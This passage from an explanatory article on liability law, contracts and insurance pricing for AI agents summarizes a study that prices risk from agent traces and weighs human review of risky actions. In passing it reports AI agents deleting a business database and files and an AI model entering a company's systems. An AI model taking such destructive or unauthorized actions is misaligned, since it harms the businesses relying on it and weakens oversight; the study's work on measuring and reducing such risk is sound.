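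Making sure that incidents are found is harder. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 records of its own tests after OpenAI disclosed a similar event. It did not find the fourth until August, then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. A heavy penalty for each incident might have discouraged these searches.

A contract could reduce that danger by charging less for harm that the developer reports itself. Suppose the developer owes $1 million for an incident it reports, and outsiders have a 5% chance of discovering one that it hides. Reporting is cheaper on average only if the penalty for a hidden incident is more than $20 million. This still rewards a developer for not looking for incidents, so the contract would also have to require regular searches, preferably with an outside auditor.

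### What liability law adds

People outside a contract can still sue for some kinds of harm, and a liability cap agreed between a vendor and its customer does not usually bind them. But they generally have to show that someone was careless and that this caused their loss, and both can be difficult to show when the evidence is in an AI company's private records. Many courts are also reluctant to award them damages for purely financial losses.

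The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes some claims easier. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, including software such as AI systems. Injured people have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A contract can't exclude or limit this liability to the injured person.

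The directive covers death, injury, some property damage, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Only individuals can claim. It could therefore help someone injured by an AI-controlled machine, but not PocketOS, whose business database was deleted, or a company whose systems an AI model had entered. The directive also doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem, because a court can't collect money that the maker doesn't have.

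### How insurers price an AI agent

An insurer has to charge enough to cover the claims it expects, its running costs, and the capital it holds for years when claims are unusually high. The customer normally bears the first part of each loss, called the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest up to a limit. Insurers also exclude risks they can't price. Xu and colleagues write that existing cyber and software insurance mainly covers data breaches, outages and professional mistakes. Damage from an agent that deletes files while using its normal permissions may not fit any of these categories.

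Some policies come closer, such as *智能控制系统责任保险条款（互联网版）* from the Chinese insurer ZhongAn (众安在线). It covers makers and operators of intelligent control systems against claims for injury and property damage from causes including faulty design, software failures, lost network signals and cyberattacks. But the victim has to make the first claim during the policy period, so a maker that lets its policy lapse has no cover for accidents that lead to claims only afterwards.

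Insurance can also back a performance guarantee, as it did for the maker of the surgical sponge system. Suppose a vendor promises that its document-checking software will get at least 95% of a random sample of 1,000 documents right each quarter, and agrees to pay the buyer $200,000 if it doesn't. If the software's true accuracy is 96%, the sample will still fall short by chance in about 5% of quarters, so an insurer covering the guarantee expects to pay about $10,000 a quarter. If the true accuracy is 94%, it expects to pay about $180,000. The insurer therefore has a strong reason to audit the software before setting a premium. It might also exclude failures that follow a change to the model or occur when the buyer uses the software on a new kind of document.

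Ordinary insurance works because most customers' losses happen independently, so total claims stay fairly steady from year to year. AI customers often share a model, and one faulty update could affect them all. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 such customers, whose claims average $1,000 each in a normal year. Each year there is also a 1% chance that a faulty update raises the average to $100,000. The insurer needs about $20 million a year in premiums to cover its expected claims, but in a bad year it owes $1 billion. Selling more of these policies doesn't help, because the bad year's claims grow as fast as the premiums.

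Xu and colleagues express this as a formula. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average claim approaches

s × (1 − s) × (B − G)²,

where *s* is the chance of the shared failure, and *B* and *G* are the average claims with and without it. In the example, the standard deviation stays at about $9,850 per customer, five times what each customer pays. Insurers can respond by setting lower limits, excluding shared failures or buying insurance of their own. Xu and colleagues also suggest that governments might have to cover the largest losses.

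Insurers also don't yet have a record of settled claims for AI agents. Xu and colleagues propose estimating losses from an agent's trace, the record of the messages it sent and the software tools it used during a task. Their method sorts the agent's actions into types, such as reading, writing, deleting, or moving money. It then scores each action on how hard it would be to reverse, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late in the task it comes, and how clearly any damage could be traced to it. The irreversibility score multiplies the others, so an action that only reads a file adds nothing to the estimated loss.

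The method combines these scores with information about the customer to estimate the expected claim:

expected claim = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)].

Here *p* is the chance of a claim, *v* is how far the agent's actions can be held responsible, and *ρ* is the share of the loss the customer keeps. *S* is the size of the loss, *D* is the deductible, *C* is the insurer's limit, and *E* is the average over possible losses. Suppose a task has a 1% chance of causing a $500,000 loss, *v* is 0.8, *ρ* is 10%, the deductible is $50,000 and the limit is $300,000. The expected claim is then 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $300,000, or $2,160.

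In a simulation of 25,000 tasks, Xu and colleagues compared this method with charging every user of an AI product the same price. The flat price differed from the calculated loss by an average of $17,700 per task, while the trace-based price differed by $569. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, and some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. Low-risk customers would then have reason to leave, which would raise the price for those who remained.

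The $569 figure makes the method look more accurate than it has been shown to be. The researchers wrote the rules that generated the simulation's losses, and the trace-based price used the same kind of information as those rules. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels produced by the rules, so the rules seem sensible, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't confirm the dollar amounts. In a separate check on 5,000 records of coding agents at work, the risk score ranked a riskier run above a safer one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which is useful but a weak basis for setting an individual premium.

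They also tested using the scores to decide when to intervene, for example by asking a person to review an action before the agent took it. On 1,000 real coding traces, this cut the estimated average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. It required reviewing 19% of tasks, while a panel of AI reviewers had to review 51% to achieve the same reduction. But the researchers assumed how much loss each intervention would prevent rather than observing people stop real damage, so the comparison between the two methods is more informative than the 72% figure.

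In the simulation, adding the heaviest extra charge for extreme losses raised the chance that premiums covered a period's claims and administrative costs from 4.5% to about 80%. The insurer still fell short in about one period in five, and fewer customers bought cover. The pricing method also needs agents with a defined job and limited permissions, so that an insurer can compare similar tasks. Xu and colleagues don't consider an unrestricted general-purpose agent insurable by itself.

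### Whether insurance makes a vendor more careful

Insurance can make a vendor less careful. Suppose the vendor facing the $100 million loss buys a policy with a $1 million deductible, and the insurer charges the same premium whatever precautions the vendor takes. The $30,000 precaution now saves the vendor only $500 a year, because the insurer pays for almost all the damage.

An insurer that can check whether the vendor has taken the precaution, and knows that it halves the risk, can give the vendor a much stronger reason to take it. With full cover, the precaution lowers expected claims from $100,000 a year to $50,000. The insurer can therefore cut the premium by up to $50,000, which is more than the precaution costs. The vendor is then certain to save money every year, instead of facing a penalty that will probably never come. This reduces the problem of delay. It also gives a small firm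 that has to buy insurance a reason to be careful that the risk of losing its own assets could not.

The checks can't cost too much. If the insurer spends $15,000 a year on audits, it can still offer a $35,000 discount. If it spends $25,000, it can offer at most $25,000, which is too small a discount to keep the vendor from skipping the precaution.

The insurer also has to know how well the precaution works. Finding out from disasters alone would take 47,000 years, so it has to rely on engineering tests and near misses, which are much more common. Traces could help, because they record risky actions that happened to do no harm. But once a vendor's premium depends on its agent's score, the vendor has a reason to lower the score without lowering the risk, perhaps by making one dangerous action look like several harmless ones.

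Xu and colleagues found that interventions reduced the worst losses, but accurate premiums alone did not. Premiums couldn't have reduced them, because the study priced a fixed set of traces. A real vendor might change its agent to get a lower premium, though the study can't show how often that would happen. The study supports making reviews of risky actions a condition of cover, so that safety doesn't depend on how the vendor responds to the price.

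If a liability cap protects the vendor, the buyer may have to insure itself against the rest of the loss. The buyer's premium then rises when the vendor is careless, but the vendor has little reason to care unless the buyer can pass on the cost or switch to a safer product. Insuring the vendor instead wouldn't help much while the cap remained. With a $2 million cap, the precaution lowers the claims that the vendor's insurer expects from $2,000 a year to $1,000, so even an insurer that knew exactly how well the precaution worked could discount the annual premium by at most $1,000.
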